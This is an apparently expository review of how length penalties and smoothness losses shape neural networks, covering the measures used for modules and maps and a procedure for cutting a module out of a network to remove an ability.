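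Rescaling also affects pruning. With c = 0.01, a unit's incoming weights shrink to a hundredth of their size and could all fall below the pruning cut-off, although they carry the same signal as before. Balancing the units before pruning makes a single cut-off less arbitrary.

Rescaling does not change correlations, so the smoothness loss does not push weights to be smaller. Unlike the length penalty, it also normally has no threshold that holds weights at zero. A weight would stay at zero only if the task and smoothness gradients happened to cancel exactly.

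### Why correlated neighbours can need more connections

The table shows three ways to connect two independent inputs of equal variance to two neighbouring units, each of which outputs the weighted sum of its inputs.

| Unit A | Unit B | Correlation | Connections | Total weight | Information kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | x2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | Both inputs |
| x1 + 0.5x2 | 0.5x1 + x2 | 0.8 | 4 | 3 | Both inputs |
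| x1 | x1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | Only x1 |

Training can raise the correlation between the separate units in the top row either by adding connections or by discarding an input. If the task needs both inputs, training has to add connections, so a smoothness loss can make the wiring denser.

Rathi and colleagues call response smoothness an efficiently computable proxy for the length of neural wiring, but it does not count connections.

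The smoothness loss does produce redundancy. It lowered the effective dimensionality of TDANN's late layer from 27.8 to 13.2. For comparison, Margalit and colleagues measured 16.7 in the corresponding part of the human visual system. In versions trained with labels, effective dimensionality fell from 76.8 to 42.7 but no category patches formed, so redundancy can rise a great deal without producing a useful map.

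A layer's effective dimensionality does not determine how many weights it uses. For example, suppose a layer of 100 units receives 100 independent inputs with equal variance. If all the units sum the same 50 inputs, their effective dimensionality is 1 and they use 5,000 connections. If each unit instead copies a different input, the effective dimensionality is 100 and they use only 100 connections. The redundant layer would be much harder to divide into separate parts.

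### TopoNets: smoothing the weights

*TopoNets* (Deb, Deb and Murty, 2025) provides the best evidence that smoothness might help with sparsity. Its loss smooths weights instead of responses. In a layer with o units and i inputs, the units lie on a sheet of height h and width w, with hw = o. Each input has its own map, $C_k$, of its weights to every unit on the sheet.

The loss compares each map with a blurred copy, $C'_k$, made by shrinking the map by a factor of 3 in each direction and enlarging it again:

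$$L_{\text{topo}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{C_k\cdot C'_k}{\lVert C_k\rVert\,\lVert C'_k\rVert}, \qquad L_{\text{total}} = L_{\text{task}} + \tau L_{\text{topo}}.$$

N is the number of maps, and τ sets the strength. The fraction is the cosine similarity between a map and its blurred copy, which is 1 when blurring only rescales the map. In a convolutional layer, each kernel has a single position on the sheet, which avoids the conflict between shared weights and a layout that gives every unit its own position. There is one map for every entry in a kernel.

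Synaptic pruning in the brain inspired the loss, but Deb and colleagues point out that the loss does not explicitly remove any weights. It can favour more of them. Suppose blurring replaces each 3 by 3 block with its average. A map with one nonzero weight has a cosine similarity of 1/3 with its blurred copy. If all nine weights in that block are equal and nonzero, the similarity is 1. The loss therefore favours nine connections over one, though it allows whole blocks to be zero. An input could connect to only one patch, but the loss would be no lower than if the input connected equally to every unit.

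Cosine similarity does not favour small weights either, because multiplying a whole map by a positive number does not change it. The same is true of an earlier loss in *End-to-end topographic networks as models of cortical map formation* (2023), which averages the cosine distance between neighbouring units' weights. Truong and Hasson's weight-similarity loss uses ordinary distance, so it falls when all the weights shrink, but that is not the same as setting some of them to zero.

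**Pruning.** After training, Deb and colleagues zeroed up to 80 per cent of the weights, starting with the smallest, and measured the drop in performance. They call this L1 pruning because it ranks weights by absolute size, but it involves no L1 penalty during training. For two sizes of image network and the language model GPT-Neo-125M, pruning reduced performance less when the network had been trained with the smoothing loss.

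Deb and colleagues conclude that the loss produces sparser weights, but redundancy could also explain their pruning results. If neighbouring units do nearly the same job, pruning slightly different weights from each may leave their combined output almost intact. Measuring the entropy of the weights before pruning, using Sheeran and colleagues' method, would help to separate the two explanations.

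They also downsampled the sheets, storing the weights at a lower resolution. Removing 80 per cent of the weights in GPT-Neo's smoothed layers cut the whole model by 19 per cent, from 125.6 million to 102.3 million parameters. Performance held up well, especially in the models with the strongest topography. Downsampling reduced the accuracy of convolutional networks to zero.

Downsampling is a more direct test of redundancy. A smooth map loses little when downsampled, just as a blurry photograph loses little when saved at a lower resolution. Downsampling produces a smaller network, which is useful in itself, but the remaining units can still be densely connected, and removing an ability depends on which connections are missing.

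Deb and colleagues also found that effective dimensionality fell as smoothness rose, with correlations of −0.85 across the vision models and −0.96 across the language models. Effective dimensionality was less strongly related to task performance, and that relation was not statistically significant. The researchers rightly treat dimensionality and weight sparsity as separate properties.

### Sparse features are different from sparse weights

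Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026) use "sparsity" in yet another sense in a newer paper, *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*. They trained a vision transformer with a penalty on the squared difference between neighbouring units' weights. They call this penalty TopoLoss, the name Deb and colleagues use, but the formula is different.

They then trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer. This second network approximates each response as a combination of a limited number of learned features. At the strongest setting, the average number of active features fell by 11 per cent, from 1,274 to 1,134. The number of dimensions needed to capture 95 per cent of the variation in responses fell from 167 to 142.

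Accuracy fell too, from 61.2 to 59.6 per cent, and differences in accuracy accounted for 72 per cent of the variation in the feature count across the nine networks. Ranka and colleagues acknowledge this confound. The count itself is also a problem, because the autoencoder they describe keeps only the 32 strongest features at a time and so cannot have more than 1,000 active at once. In any case, a drop in active features would mean the responses had become simpler to describe, but the experiment did not measure whether the weights had become sparser.

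### Adding L1 to a smoothness loss

Since the smoothness loss has no pull towards zero, the obvious remedy is to add one:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{smooth}} + \mu\sum|w|.$$

Ideally, the smoothness term would organise the responses while L1 removed every connection not needed for the task or the map. This may work at low μ, because many sets of weights can produce the same responses, and L1 would favour those with the smallest total magnitude.

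At higher μ, the two terms are likely to conflict, because L1 penalises the redundancy that smoothness encourages. Suppose one ReLU unit carries a signal through an incoming and an outgoing weight of 1, giving an L1 penalty of 2μ. If n identical units carry the same signal together, each needs two weights whose product is 1/n. The L1 penalty is smallest when every weight is $1/\sqrt{n}$, which gives $2\mu\sqrt{n}$. Nine neighbouring units that replaced one in this way would have perfectly matched responses, but three times the L1 penalty.

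A strong L1 penalty could therefore leave a map with a few active units surrounded by silent ones. The smoothness loss could not reactivate the silent units, because they have no usable correlations and their incoming weights receive no gradient.

In networks with normalisation, L1 could fail in the opposite way, by shrinking all of a layer's incoming weights together. This would steadily lower the L1 term without raising either of the other terms, but it would not remove any connections. Counting how many weights are small relative to the largest in their layer would reveal this.

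A limited search of preprints found no experiment that adds an L1 penalty to a smoothness loss, though one may exist elsewhere. TopoNets comes close, but it prunes weights after training, so the network cannot adapt to having fewer. A proper test would train networks with neither term, with each alone and with both, tune the strengths of the terms so that task performance is similar, and compare the maps and the number of remaining weights.

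Even if the combination works, L1 could thin out a patch's connections without making the remaining ones stay inside the patch or lead to the matching patch in the next layer, because it does not depend on position. A length penalty with A above zero would encourage sparsity as L1 does and also favour short connections, so it is a more natural choice to combine with a smoothness loss in a fully connected network. It might even suit a convolutional network laid out as in TopoNets, where each kernel has one position, so each shared weight has one length.

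## Checking whether you got modules, maps or both

A network can finish training with a low spatial loss and still contain neither modules nor a useful map. The length penalty also falls when weights merely shrink, and the smoothness loss can fall because all the units share one signal. To find out what training produced, you have to test the finished network separately for modules, using its weights, and for maps, using its units' responses and positions.

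### Measuring modules

Network scientists usually measure modularity with a number called Q. Treat every unit as a point and the absolute value of every weight as the strength of a link, then divide the units into groups. Q is the share of the total weight that lies inside groups, minus the share that would lie there by chance:

$$Q = \frac{1}{2m}\sum_{i,j}\Big(A_{ij} - \frac{k_i k_j}{2m}\Big)\,\delta_{ij}.$$

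Here $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between units i and j, $k_i$ is the total strength of unit i's links, and m is the total link strength in the whole network. $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if the two units are in the same group and 0 otherwise. The chance level is what you would expect if links formed at random but each unit's total link strength stayed the same.

Suppose two groups each have an inside weight of 9, and a crossing weight of 1 joins them. Of the total weight of 19, 18 lies inside the groups, a share of 0.95. Each group has half of the link ends, so half of the weight would fall inside groups by chance. Q is therefore 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45. The isolation of each group is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9.

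The two measures have different weaknesses. The highest possible Q for k equal groups is 1 − 1/k, which is 0.5 for two groups and 0.9 for ten, so Q is hard to compare between networks with different numbers of groups. Isolation rises with group size. If a network spreads its weight evenly over all pairs of units, a random group containing 90 per cent of the units has an isolation of 0.82, so a fair test compares a module's isolation with that of random groups of the same size.

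Trying every possible division would take far too long, so a common shortcut is the Louvain algorithm. It starts with each unit in its own group, moves units to whichever group raises Q most, then treats each group as a single unit and repeats.

This works less well for feedforward networks, because the chance level in Q assumes that any two units could connect. Suppose a network has four layers of the same width, and every unit has an equal link to every unit in the next layer. If the first two layers form one group and the last two form another, two-thirds of the weight lies inside the groups, compared with half by chance. Q is therefore 0.17, even though the network has no separately wired abilities. A dense network of the same shape is a better baseline than zero.

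Soligo and colleagues found that the standard algorithm often produced groups covering too few layers, and that input units with many connections disrupted its grouping. They first grouped the other units without the inputs, then assigned each input to the group with which it had the strongest connections. Next they merged neighbouring groups as long as this raised the sum of average isolation and an agreement score. Merging raised isolation by 16.8 per cent and agreement by 33.7 per cent on average. Part of this gain is built in, because merging two groups turns the weight between them into weight inside one group, and the procedure keeps only merges that raise the total.

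The agreement score compares two ways of grouping the same units, one based on weights and the other on correlations between activations. Let S be the number of pairs of units that share a group in the first grouping, F the number in the second, B the number in both, and T the number of all pairs. The adjusted Rand index is

$$\text{ARI} = \frac{B - SF/T}{\tfrac12(S+F) - SF/T}.$$

The index is 1 for identical groupings and about 0 for unrelated ones, though the formula that Soligo and colleagues print would divide by zero for identical groupings. In small networks, a single misplaced unit can halve the index. For example, if the weights divide eight units into two groups of four, and the correlations give the same division except that one unit is in the other group, then S is 12, F is 13, B is 9 and T is 28, and the index is only 0.49.

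A low index does not rule out modules. In the earlier four-unit example, the two units in each separate module were negatively correlated, so grouping units by correlation would split each module. Soligo and colleagues also found that correlations gave less distinct groups in densely connected networks, and they trust the index less when the penalty is weak.

### Measuring maps

The simplest check for a map is to plot the similarity of every pair of units against the distance between them. The curve falls with distance if there is a map and stays flat if similar units are scattered.

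Margalit and colleagues condense this curve into their smoothness score. At each distance, they calculate the average difference $x$ in what two units prefer, such as the difference in preferred edge angle. The score is

$$S = \frac{\max(x) - x_0}{x_0},$$

where $x_0$ is the value for the nearest pairs. If all angles are equally common, randomly chosen units differ by 45 degrees on average. The mean score of 0.71 in TDANN's early layer would then correspond to a difference of about 26 degrees between the nearest units.

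In their work on the part of the visual cortex that recognises objects, Blauch, Behrmann and Plaut (2022), in *A connectivity-constrained computational account of topographic organization in primate high-level visual cortex*, use a different summary:

$$T_g = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i,j}\frac{z(r_{ij})}{D_{ij}}.$$

Here m is the number of pairs, $D_{ij}$ is the distance between units i and j, and z rescales the correlations so that their average is 0 and their standard deviation is 1. This rescaling prevents a network from scoring well merely because all its units respond alike, but it also enlarges tiny differences. If every correlation is between 0.98 and 0.99, $T_g$ can still be high, so it makes sense to check the unscaled curve too.

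Moran's I, which Truong and Hasson used, needs just one number per unit, such as its activation for one image or its preference for faces. With $v_{ij}$ equal to 1 for neighbours and 0 for other pairs, it is

$$I = \frac{N}{\sum_{i,j} v_{ij}}\cdot\frac{\sum_{i,j} v_{ij}(a_i-\bar a)(a_j-\bar a)}{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2}.$$

Moran's I is 0.6 for six units in a row with the values 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, and −1 for 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0. A random arrangement gives a value slightly below zero on average. The measure does not suit edge angles directly, because 1 degree and 179 degrees are almost the same orientation but very different numbers.

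Counting the patches requires a separate measure. Margalit and colleagues calculated how much more strongly each unit responded to one category than to the others, smoothed the resulting map, and applied a threshold. They then counted the contiguous regions with areas between 1 and 45 square centimetres. Lowering the threshold can join two patches or reveal a third, and they used different settings for human brains and for different kinds of model. A count that stays the same over a range of thresholds is more convincing than one from a single setting.

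Margalit and colleagues use another method to find pinwheels. They go around the eight squares surrounding a point on the map and add up the changes in preferred angle. In a smooth region the changes cancel, but around a pinwheel they add up to 180 degrees in one direction or the other. Scrambled regions can produce the same total by chance, so Margalit and colleagues exclude points where nearby units have very mixed preferences.

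### What each measure depends on

No measure can replace the others because they use different information about the network:

| Measure | Weights | Responses | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q and isolation | Yes | No | No |
| Agreement between groupings | Yes | Yes | No |
| Similarity against distance, Moran's I, patch count | No | Yes | Yes |
| Length penalty | Yes | No | Yes |

Shuffling the position labels destroys a map, and changing the test images can alter it, but neither changes Q. Rewiring a layer so that its units give the same responses through different input connections changes Q and isolation but not the map.

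A high Q does not guarantee distinct modules. In the earlier chain, each hidden unit adds two neighbouring inputs. With a thousand hidden units, dividing the chain into 45 equal stretches would give a Q of about 0.96. But nothing in the wiring marks where one stretch ends and the next begins, so moving all the boundaries slightly would give almost the same Q. This is a concern with a length penalty, which favours local connections of this kind. Running the Louvain algorithm several times, with the units in a different order each time, should reveal the problem, because real modules keep the same boundaries from run to run.

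### Connection costs and separate wiring

In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) tested the effect of connection costs with simulated evolution instead of gradient descent. Their small networks received eight pixels, four on the left and four on the right, and the task was to detect whether both sides contained an object. Selection depended on performance alone in one condition, and in the other it also favoured networks with a low total of squared connection lengths. The length criterion applied only a quarter of the time, so performance mattered more. Each condition had 50 runs of 25,000 generations.

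| Result | Performance alone | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Left and right inputs in different groups | 0% of runs | 56% of runs |
| Separate units that solve each side perfectly | 0% of runs | 39% of runs |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |

The connection cost produced modules, and in these networks it also improved performance. Clune and colleagues suggest this was because evolution had fewer connections to tune. The modular networks also adapted faster. When the task changed from detecting objects on both sides to detecting an object on either side, they solved it in a median of 3 generations, compared with 65 for the others.

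Distance was not essential, though. Clune and colleagues got similar results when the cost counted connections and ignored their lengths. The median Q was still 0.35 when they placed the inputs at random, which mixed the left and right pixels together. As in Bullinaria's simulations, keeping connections scarce was enough to separate the two halves of the task.

The cost also raised Q on a task that required combining information from all eight pixels and had no natural halves. The increase was smaller than on the two-sided task, but it shows that sparse wiring raises Q by itself. The second and third rows of the table are therefore better evidence than the first.

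Soligo and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of distance. They trained grid-world networks without the distance weighting in the penalty, and others without the swaps. Neither version separated into modules as clearly as the one with both. Distance can affect Q and isolation indirectly, because the penalty favours nearby connections when several sets of connections would work equally well. Over many such choices, this can turn slight local groupings into separate strands.

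They ran their module detection on ten networks at each penalty strength. Average isolation and the agreement score both rose with the penalty. The modules separated earliest in the second and third layers of weights, while still sharing inputs in the first layer. Someone who wants to remove a module would therefore look for remaining connections on the input side.

They also trained a network to play Pong, in which the player moves a bat along one line, and it formed a single sparse module. A length penalty can make a network's wiring sparser, but it can't split the network into separate modules when the task has no separate parts.

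In *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning*, Mészáros, Knight and colleagues (2025) made the units' positions trainable. Their recurrent spiking network had 128 hidden units and was trained to recognise spoken digits. Pulses took longer to travel between units that were farther apart, so moving a unit changed when its signals arrived, and gradient descent could move units to improve performance. Performance on the task therefore depended on the layout, which is not true of the networks discussed so far.

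Mészáros and colleagues compared three kinds of network, with 20 random starts for each. The first learned a separate delay for every connection and had no layout. The second learned positions, with a plain L1 penalty on the weights between hidden units. The third also learned positions, but its L1 penalty increased with distance. (They divided the distances by their average, so that a growing network did not automatically face a stronger penalty.)

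Only the networks whose penalty included distance became steadily more modular as the penalty increased. In the other two groups, modularity peaked before the strongest setting. Including distance also gave the most economical wiring, but the networks without it had a higher clustering coefficient, which measures how often two units connected to the same third unit are also connected to each other. High clustering does not mean separate modules, because close-knit neighbourhoods can overlap across a whole network.

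At the strongest penalty, the two groups without a distance cost no longer used their recurrent connections. Mészáros and colleagues could delete all of these connections without losing accuracy, so any modularity measured there describes leftover weights. The results at weaker penalties are a better guide to how distance affects a working network.

Networks with learned positions also formed a kind of map, with or without the distance penalty. Inputs for similar sound frequencies connected most strongly to nearby parts of the hidden layer. Some spatial order can therefore emerge without a spatial loss when position affects what a network can compute.

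### When short connections produce a map

The recurrent network that Liu and colleagues trained on 20 cognitive tasks is a clear small example of a map produced by a length penalty. They measured how much the activation of each of its 400 hidden units varied within each task, then grouped units with similar profiles, such as those that varied only during the same few tasks.

They measured the share of isolated units, meaning those with no member of their own group among their eight neighbours, and how widely each group spread across the sheet. If ten equally common groups were scattered at random on a full grid, about 43 per cent of units would be isolated, because each of a unit's eight neighbours would have a one in ten chance of belonging to its group.

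The actual chance level came from the 10,000 reshufflings mentioned earlier. Only the network trained with a length penalty and swaps was clearly better organised than chance, and this was true on both measures.

Liu and colleagues call this anatomical modularity, but their two measures use only responses and positions, so they are evidence of a map. The connections did weaken with distance, which is consistent with both separate modules and the continuous chain described above. Measuring how isolated each functional group is would distinguish the two.

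Blauch and colleagues found that a length penalty was not enough by itself. Their model starts with a standard image network, which has already learned to recognise pictures. Its outputs pass through three square sheets in turn, each with 32 by 32 positions. They trained the sheets on 150,000 images from 300 categories, with equal numbers of faces, objects and scenes. The length penalty was

$$L_w = \sum_{i,j} D_{ij}^2\,\frac{w_{ij}^2}{1+w_{ij}^2}.$$

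This penalty is close to the squared penalty for small weights, so it rarely produces exact zeros. It levels off for large weights. At a given distance, a weight of 3 reaches 90 per cent of the maximum penalty, so increasing it further adds little.

The full model also had two restrictions based on the brain. Each position had one excitatory unit, whose outgoing weights were all positive, and one inhibitory unit, whose outgoing weights were all negative. Only the excitatory units could send signals to the next sheet. The full model developed clear patches for faces, objects and scenes, and the patches lined up from sheet to sheet.

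Blauch and colleagues then removed the restrictions separately and together, and tested versions with and without connections inside each sheet. This gave seven different architectures:

| Connections to the next sheet | Separate excitatory and inhibitory units | Resulting map |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | No | Weak |
| Positive from some units, negative from others | Yes | Somewhat stronger |
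| Positive only | No | As strong as in the full model |
| Positive only | Yes | Strong (the full model) |

The connections inside each sheet made little difference to the maps, although the networks without them were more than 4 percentage points less accurate.

A badly chosen penalty strength is unlikely to explain the weak maps in the networks without sign restrictions. Blauch and colleagues trained every architecture at a range of strengths, picked the strength with the highest $T_g$, and trained a new network at that strength.

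**Why the signs matter.** A length penalty encourages neighbouring units to draw on the same nearby inputs, but it does not depend on the signs of the weights. Suppose two neighbours both read the independent inputs x1 and x2, which have the same variance:

| First unit | Second unit | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | x1 + 0.5x2 | 0.95 |
| x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 | 0 |
| x1 + x2 | −x1 − x2 | −1 |

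The last two pairs have exactly the same length penalty. With signs free, two neighbours can share all their wiring and still have any correlation. If all the weights must be positive, the second and third pairs are impossible, and shared inputs make neighbours respond alike. (Strongly negative correlations between the inputs themselves could still undo this.)

Positive weights could make the whole sheet respond alike, so something must also keep distant units different. The task helps, because a network whose units all respond alike cannot distinguish 300 categories. Blauch and colleagues think normalisation also helps. At each step, the model subtracts the sheet's average activity and divides by the standard deviation. For four units, inputs of 5, 5, 1 and 1 become 1, 1, −1 and −1, and the ReLU then sets the last two to zero. A strongly driven region thus silences weakly driven ones elsewhere.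 Most networks without normalisation were too unstable to train, and those that did train had weaker maps.

Separating excitatory from inhibitory units without restricting the feedforward connections has a weaker effect, probably because a unit in the next sheet can still receive a signal with either sign from almost the same distance. Excitatory and inhibitory units at the same position tend to have similar responses, so the connection can come from whichever unit has the needed sign.

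When Blauch and colleagues compared architectures at the same penalty strength, those with clear patches had the lowest wiring cost. In this model, short wires and smooth maps occur together, but only when the signs of the weights are restricted.

Liu and colleagues did not restrict the signs of the weights in their recurrent network, yet its functional groups still clustered in space. The two results may not conflict, because they rest on different definitions of similarity. Liu and colleagues grouped units by how much their activity varied within each task, which is the same whether a unit's activity rises or falls in response to a given input. Two units with exactly opposite activations would therefore have identical profiles and belong to the same group, but under $T_g$ they would be the most dissimilar pair possible.

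Liu and colleagues also used swaps and a penalty that pushes weights to zero, so similarity is not the only difference. One way to test how much similarity matters would be to recalculate the curves for the networks with unrestricted signs, using the absolute value of each correlation. If a clear map appeared, the length penalty would already be placing units that use the same information close together, even when they respond in opposite directions.

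**Patches in this model are not modules.** Blauch and colleagues tried to identify categories from the activity of small regions of the last sheet, each made up of the tenth of the sheet's units nearest to a given point. Every region let them identify faces, objects and scenes clearly better than chance. They concluded from this, and from damaging the patches, that the model is highly specialised but not strictly modular.

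### What the smoothness loss produces

A smoothness loss rewards smooth maps directly, so getting them is less surprising. Features that the loss doesn't specify, such as pinwheels and the number of patches, are more informative.

The early layer of TDANN had 2.0 to 2.3 pinwheels per square, where the side of the square is the distance over which preferred angles repeat. Macaque monkeys have about 3.1. Networks that Margalit and colleagues trained without the spatial loss had 0.2 to 0.8, and untrained networks had none. TDANN's early layer also had smooth maps of preferred stripe width and colour. In its late layer, patches formed for faces, bodies, written characters, places and objects.

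As in the 2020 networks, the patches depended on the training images. When Margalit and colleagues trained networks on noise or simple artificial patterns, they got maps like those of the early visual cortex but not a realistic arrangement of categories. Getting a patch for a particular ability therefore probably requires training data in which that ability is distinct.

Rathi and colleagues' TopoLM shows that the correlated-response loss also works outside vision. After training on text, its layers contained some patches that responded more strongly to nouns and others that responded more strongly to verbs. The training text had no part-of-speech labels, so the distinction had to come from learning to predict text. But a patch that responds more strongly to nouns may still carry information about verbs, and finding one doesn't show how many weights connect it to the rest of the model.

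Margalit and colleagues also compared TDANN with a version of Blauch and colleagues' length-penalty network trained on the same images:

| | Human brain | TDANN (smoothness loss) | Length-penalty network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness of category maps | (reference) | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Number of patches | (reference) | No significant difference | More than twice as many |
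| Average patch size | (reference) | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Overlap of face and body units | 0.66 to 0.72 | 0.63 to 0.71 | 0.52 |
| Overlap of face and place units | 0.40 to 0.45 | 0.14 to 0.26 | 0.36 |

An overlap of 0.5 means that the positions of the two kinds of unit are unrelated, and 0 means that they are completely separate. TDANN is closer to the brain than the length-penalty network in the number of patches and in the overlap of face and body units. But it separates face units from place units too strongly, and the length-penalty network is closer on that measure. TDANN also has patches for objects, which the human data lack.

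This comes close to a direct comparison of the two losses, but the networks differ in other ways. TDANN is convolutional throughout and was trained without labels, while the length-penalty network was trained with labels and has a layout only in its last few layers. The comparison also covers only maps, so it does not show whether either network has separate modules. A cleaner test would train the same fully connected architecture on the same task once with each loss, compare the trained networks at matched accuracy, and report isolation alongside the map measures.

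### What the virtual fibres measure

Margalit and colleagues' argument that smoothness shortens wiring rests on the virtual-fibre test, the earlier calculation with imaginary fibres between the most active units of two successive layers. It has three steps:

1. Find a set of starting points in the first layer, such that active units are close to a starting point on average. The limit is 10 millimetres in late layers and 0.9 millimetres in early ones. The more scattered the activity, the more starting points this takes.
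2. Find the same number of end points among the active units of the second layer.
3. Pair starting points with end points, draw a straight fibre between the points in each pair, and add up the lengths.

The total fell as the smoothness loss became stronger, and it was lower in TDANN than in networks trained with labels or with the absolute form of the loss.

The test responds mainly to how many separate places are active. Suppose each sheet is 70 millimetres wide, the sheets lie side by side, and each has one active patch in the same place. The test then requires one 70-millimetre fibre. If the activity were spread over ten places, it would require ten fibres totalling about 700 millimetres.

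The alignment of the two layers matters much less. If the second patch were moved 30 millimetres to the right, the fibre would be 100 millimetres long with the second sheet on the right, 40 with it on the left, and 76 with it above or below. Margalit and colleagues average the lengths from these four arrangements, which gives 73 millimetres, an increase of only 4 per cent. Shorter virtual fibres are therefore mostly a sign that units active at the same time sit together, which is close to what the smoothness loss already rewards.

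The test estimates how much fibre a brain would need if it had to connect only the regions that are active together. The fibres do not follow the artificial network's weights, so short fibres do not show that the network has separate modules. For example, a picture of a person in a landscape might activate a face patch and a place patch in both layers. The second face patch might receive all its input from the first face patch, or some input from every unit in the first layer. If the activity is the same, the test draws the same two fibres in both cases, but the isolation of the face patches would be high in the first case and low in the second.

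### Does smoothness stand in for short wires?

The case for using smoothness as a substitute for short connections depends on the signs of the weights. Long-range connections in the cortex come mostly from excitatory neurons. Blauch and colleagues' results suggest that short connections lead to smooth maps when long-range connections are restricted in this way and units compete. The substitution therefore has some support in a model of the brain.

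In an ordinary artificial network, weights can be positive or negative, and in the same experiments short connections produced only weak maps. Maps don't reliably show that connections are short either, because the virtual-fibre test does not use the network's weights. A smoothness loss may still be worth using for the maps it produces, but anyone who wants it to produce shorter wires or separate modules should calculate the length penalty and the isolation of each patch from the actual weights. The penalty should be lower, and the isolation greater, than in a network trained without the spatial loss whose units have been rearranged into the best possible layout.

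## Cutting a module out and measuring the damage

Isolation and cut weight only describe how a group of units is connected. Finding out whether a module is safe to remove requires removing it from a copy of the network and testing what the rest can still do.

### Four conditions for a clean excision

An excision is clean if it meets four conditions:

1. The target ability fails.
2. The other abilities survive.
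3. No copy of the target ability remains elsewhere in the network.
4. Brief retraining does not restore it.

Judging whether a model fails after a module is cut out requires a reference level, and chance is usually too strict. A language model that has never read a virology paper can still predict many of its words, because much of the paper is ordinary English. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares each excision with a model trained without the target data. In one test on children's stories, such a model did as well on a kind of story it had never seen as an ordinary model did after 65 per cent of its training. An excision that lowers performance to the level of a model trained without the data has removed about as much as anyone could expect.

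The third and fourth conditions matter because an ability can fail while most of what supports it is still there, as when only the last connection to an output is cut. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, cite evidence that models pruned to remove a concept can relearn it very quickly, and suggest that this may be because it is hard to find exactly the right units after training.

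One way to look for a copy is to freeze the remaining network and train a small classifier on its activations to perform the target task. Success is evidence of a copy only if the classifier does better than it would on the same reference, a network that never learned the target ability, because that network may also hold information the classifier can use. For example, Cloud and colleagues trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, on five of the ten handwritten digits. Its compressed codes still held enough information to reconstruct the other five with low error.

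### The procedure

1. Choose the units, using either their weights (a structural module) or their responses (a patch). Keep the data for this step separate from the test data.
2. Replace the units' outputs with zero or with their average values.
3. Test the target ability and each of the other abilities separately.
4. Repeat the test with two other sets of the same size, one chosen at random and one made up of the units most selective for the target ability, wherever they are.
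5. Delete the chosen units permanently, retrain the network on a small amount of target data, and test it again.

Replacing a module's activations with zero can give a different result from replacing them with their averages. Suppose a unit's activation averages 5 and always lies between 4.8 and 5.2, and a unit in the next layer receives it through a weight of 1. Replacing the activation with zero lowers the next unit's input by about 5 for every example, which could stop that unit from activating, even though the removed unit carried little information. Replacing it with the average changes the input by at most 0.2. Zeroing therefore removes both the unit's information and a constant input that the next layer relied on.

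Either replacement can produce a smaller network, because you can add the constant's contribution to the next layer's biases and delete the unit. It makes sense to calculate the average from data for the abilities you want to keep, since the network will have to work on that kind of data.

The random set shows whether the damage is specific to the chosen units, but it should be drawn only from active units. In the recurrent network with 400 hidden units described earlier, only about 100 were still important after training. A random set of 40 from the whole sheet would contain about 10 important units, so almost any deliberate choice would look effective by comparison.

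The selectivity-ranked set is a harder comparison. If removing that set gives an equally clean result, the engineer could have found the units without using the layout.

The last step requires deleting the module's incoming weights and biases as well as its outgoing weights. If only the outgoing weights were set to zero, the units would still respond as before, and retraining could quickly reconnect the whole module.

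The retraining can usefully follow Roland and colleagues, who fine-tuned each network on 512 sequences of target text, about half a million tokens, and kept the version with the lowest loss on other target text. They gave the same fine-tuning to a comparison network that had been trained on everything except the target data. If the excised network recovers further than the comparison network, the excision probably left something useful behind.

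### What low cut weight guarantees

Suppose we remove a set of units M. Let $a_j$ be the activation of a removed unit, $c_j$ the constant that replaces it, and $w_{jk}$ its weight to a surviving unit k. The input to unit k then changes by

$$|\Delta z_k| = \Big|\sum_{j\in M} w_{jk}(a_j-c_j)\Big| \le \Big(\sum_{j\in M}|w_{jk}|\Big)\,\max_{j\in M}|a_j-c_j|.$$

When the constants are zero, the last factor is the largest activation in the module. If the weights crossing from the module to unit k add up to 0.05, and no activation exceeds 3, the input to unit k changes by at most 0.05 × 3 = 0.15. A ReLU can't enlarge a change, so unit k's activation also changes by at most 0.15. If the activations run from 0 to 3 and each averages 1, replacing them with their averages lowers the limit to 0.05 × 2 = 0.10.

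This gives a guarantee for a classifier whose output scores receive the crossing weights directly. If no score can move by more than 0.15, the classifier's answer stays the same for every input where the winning score leads by more than 0.30.

The guarantee weakens with depth. If every surviving unit in one layer changes by up to 0.15, and a unit in the next layer has incoming weights that add up to 2, its input can change by 0.30. Any change that reaches it directly from the module adds to this. Ten such layers would multiply the original limit by about a thousand. The real change is usually much smaller because many effects cancel, but a test is needed to confirm this.

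The damage from cutting the crossing weights also depends on the activations they multiply. Rescaling ReLU units could reduce the crossing weight to 0.005 and raise the largest activation to 30, but their product, which limits the change, would still be 0.15. Normalisation can increase the damage. If a layer's inputs have a standard deviation of 0.1, dividing by it turns a change of 0.15 into one of about 1.5.

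In a feedforward network, removing a module affects the remaining units only through its outgoing weights. Suppose a module has an internal weight of 5, an incoming weight of 5 from the rest of the network and an outgoing weight of 0.05. Its isolation is only 0.50, because isolation counts weights in both directions, but removing it would have almost no effect on the remaining units. Outgoing cut weight is therefore worth measuring separately for excision. In a recurrent network, small changes can feed back and build up over time, so small outgoing weights limit the damage only for a single step.

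Low cut weight supports only the second condition. A module can be easy to remove even if it is unrelated to the ability you want to eliminate, or if the network has a second working copy of that ability elsewhere.

### Why a smooth map gives no such limit

The smoothness loss on a layer does not depend on the layer's outgoing weights, so it is the same whether removing a patch changes later units a little or a lot. Suppose a patch of nine units, each with activations up to 3, connects to one unit outside it. If the nine weights add up to 0.05, removing the patch changes that unit's input by at most 0.15. If each weight is 1, the change can be as large as 27.

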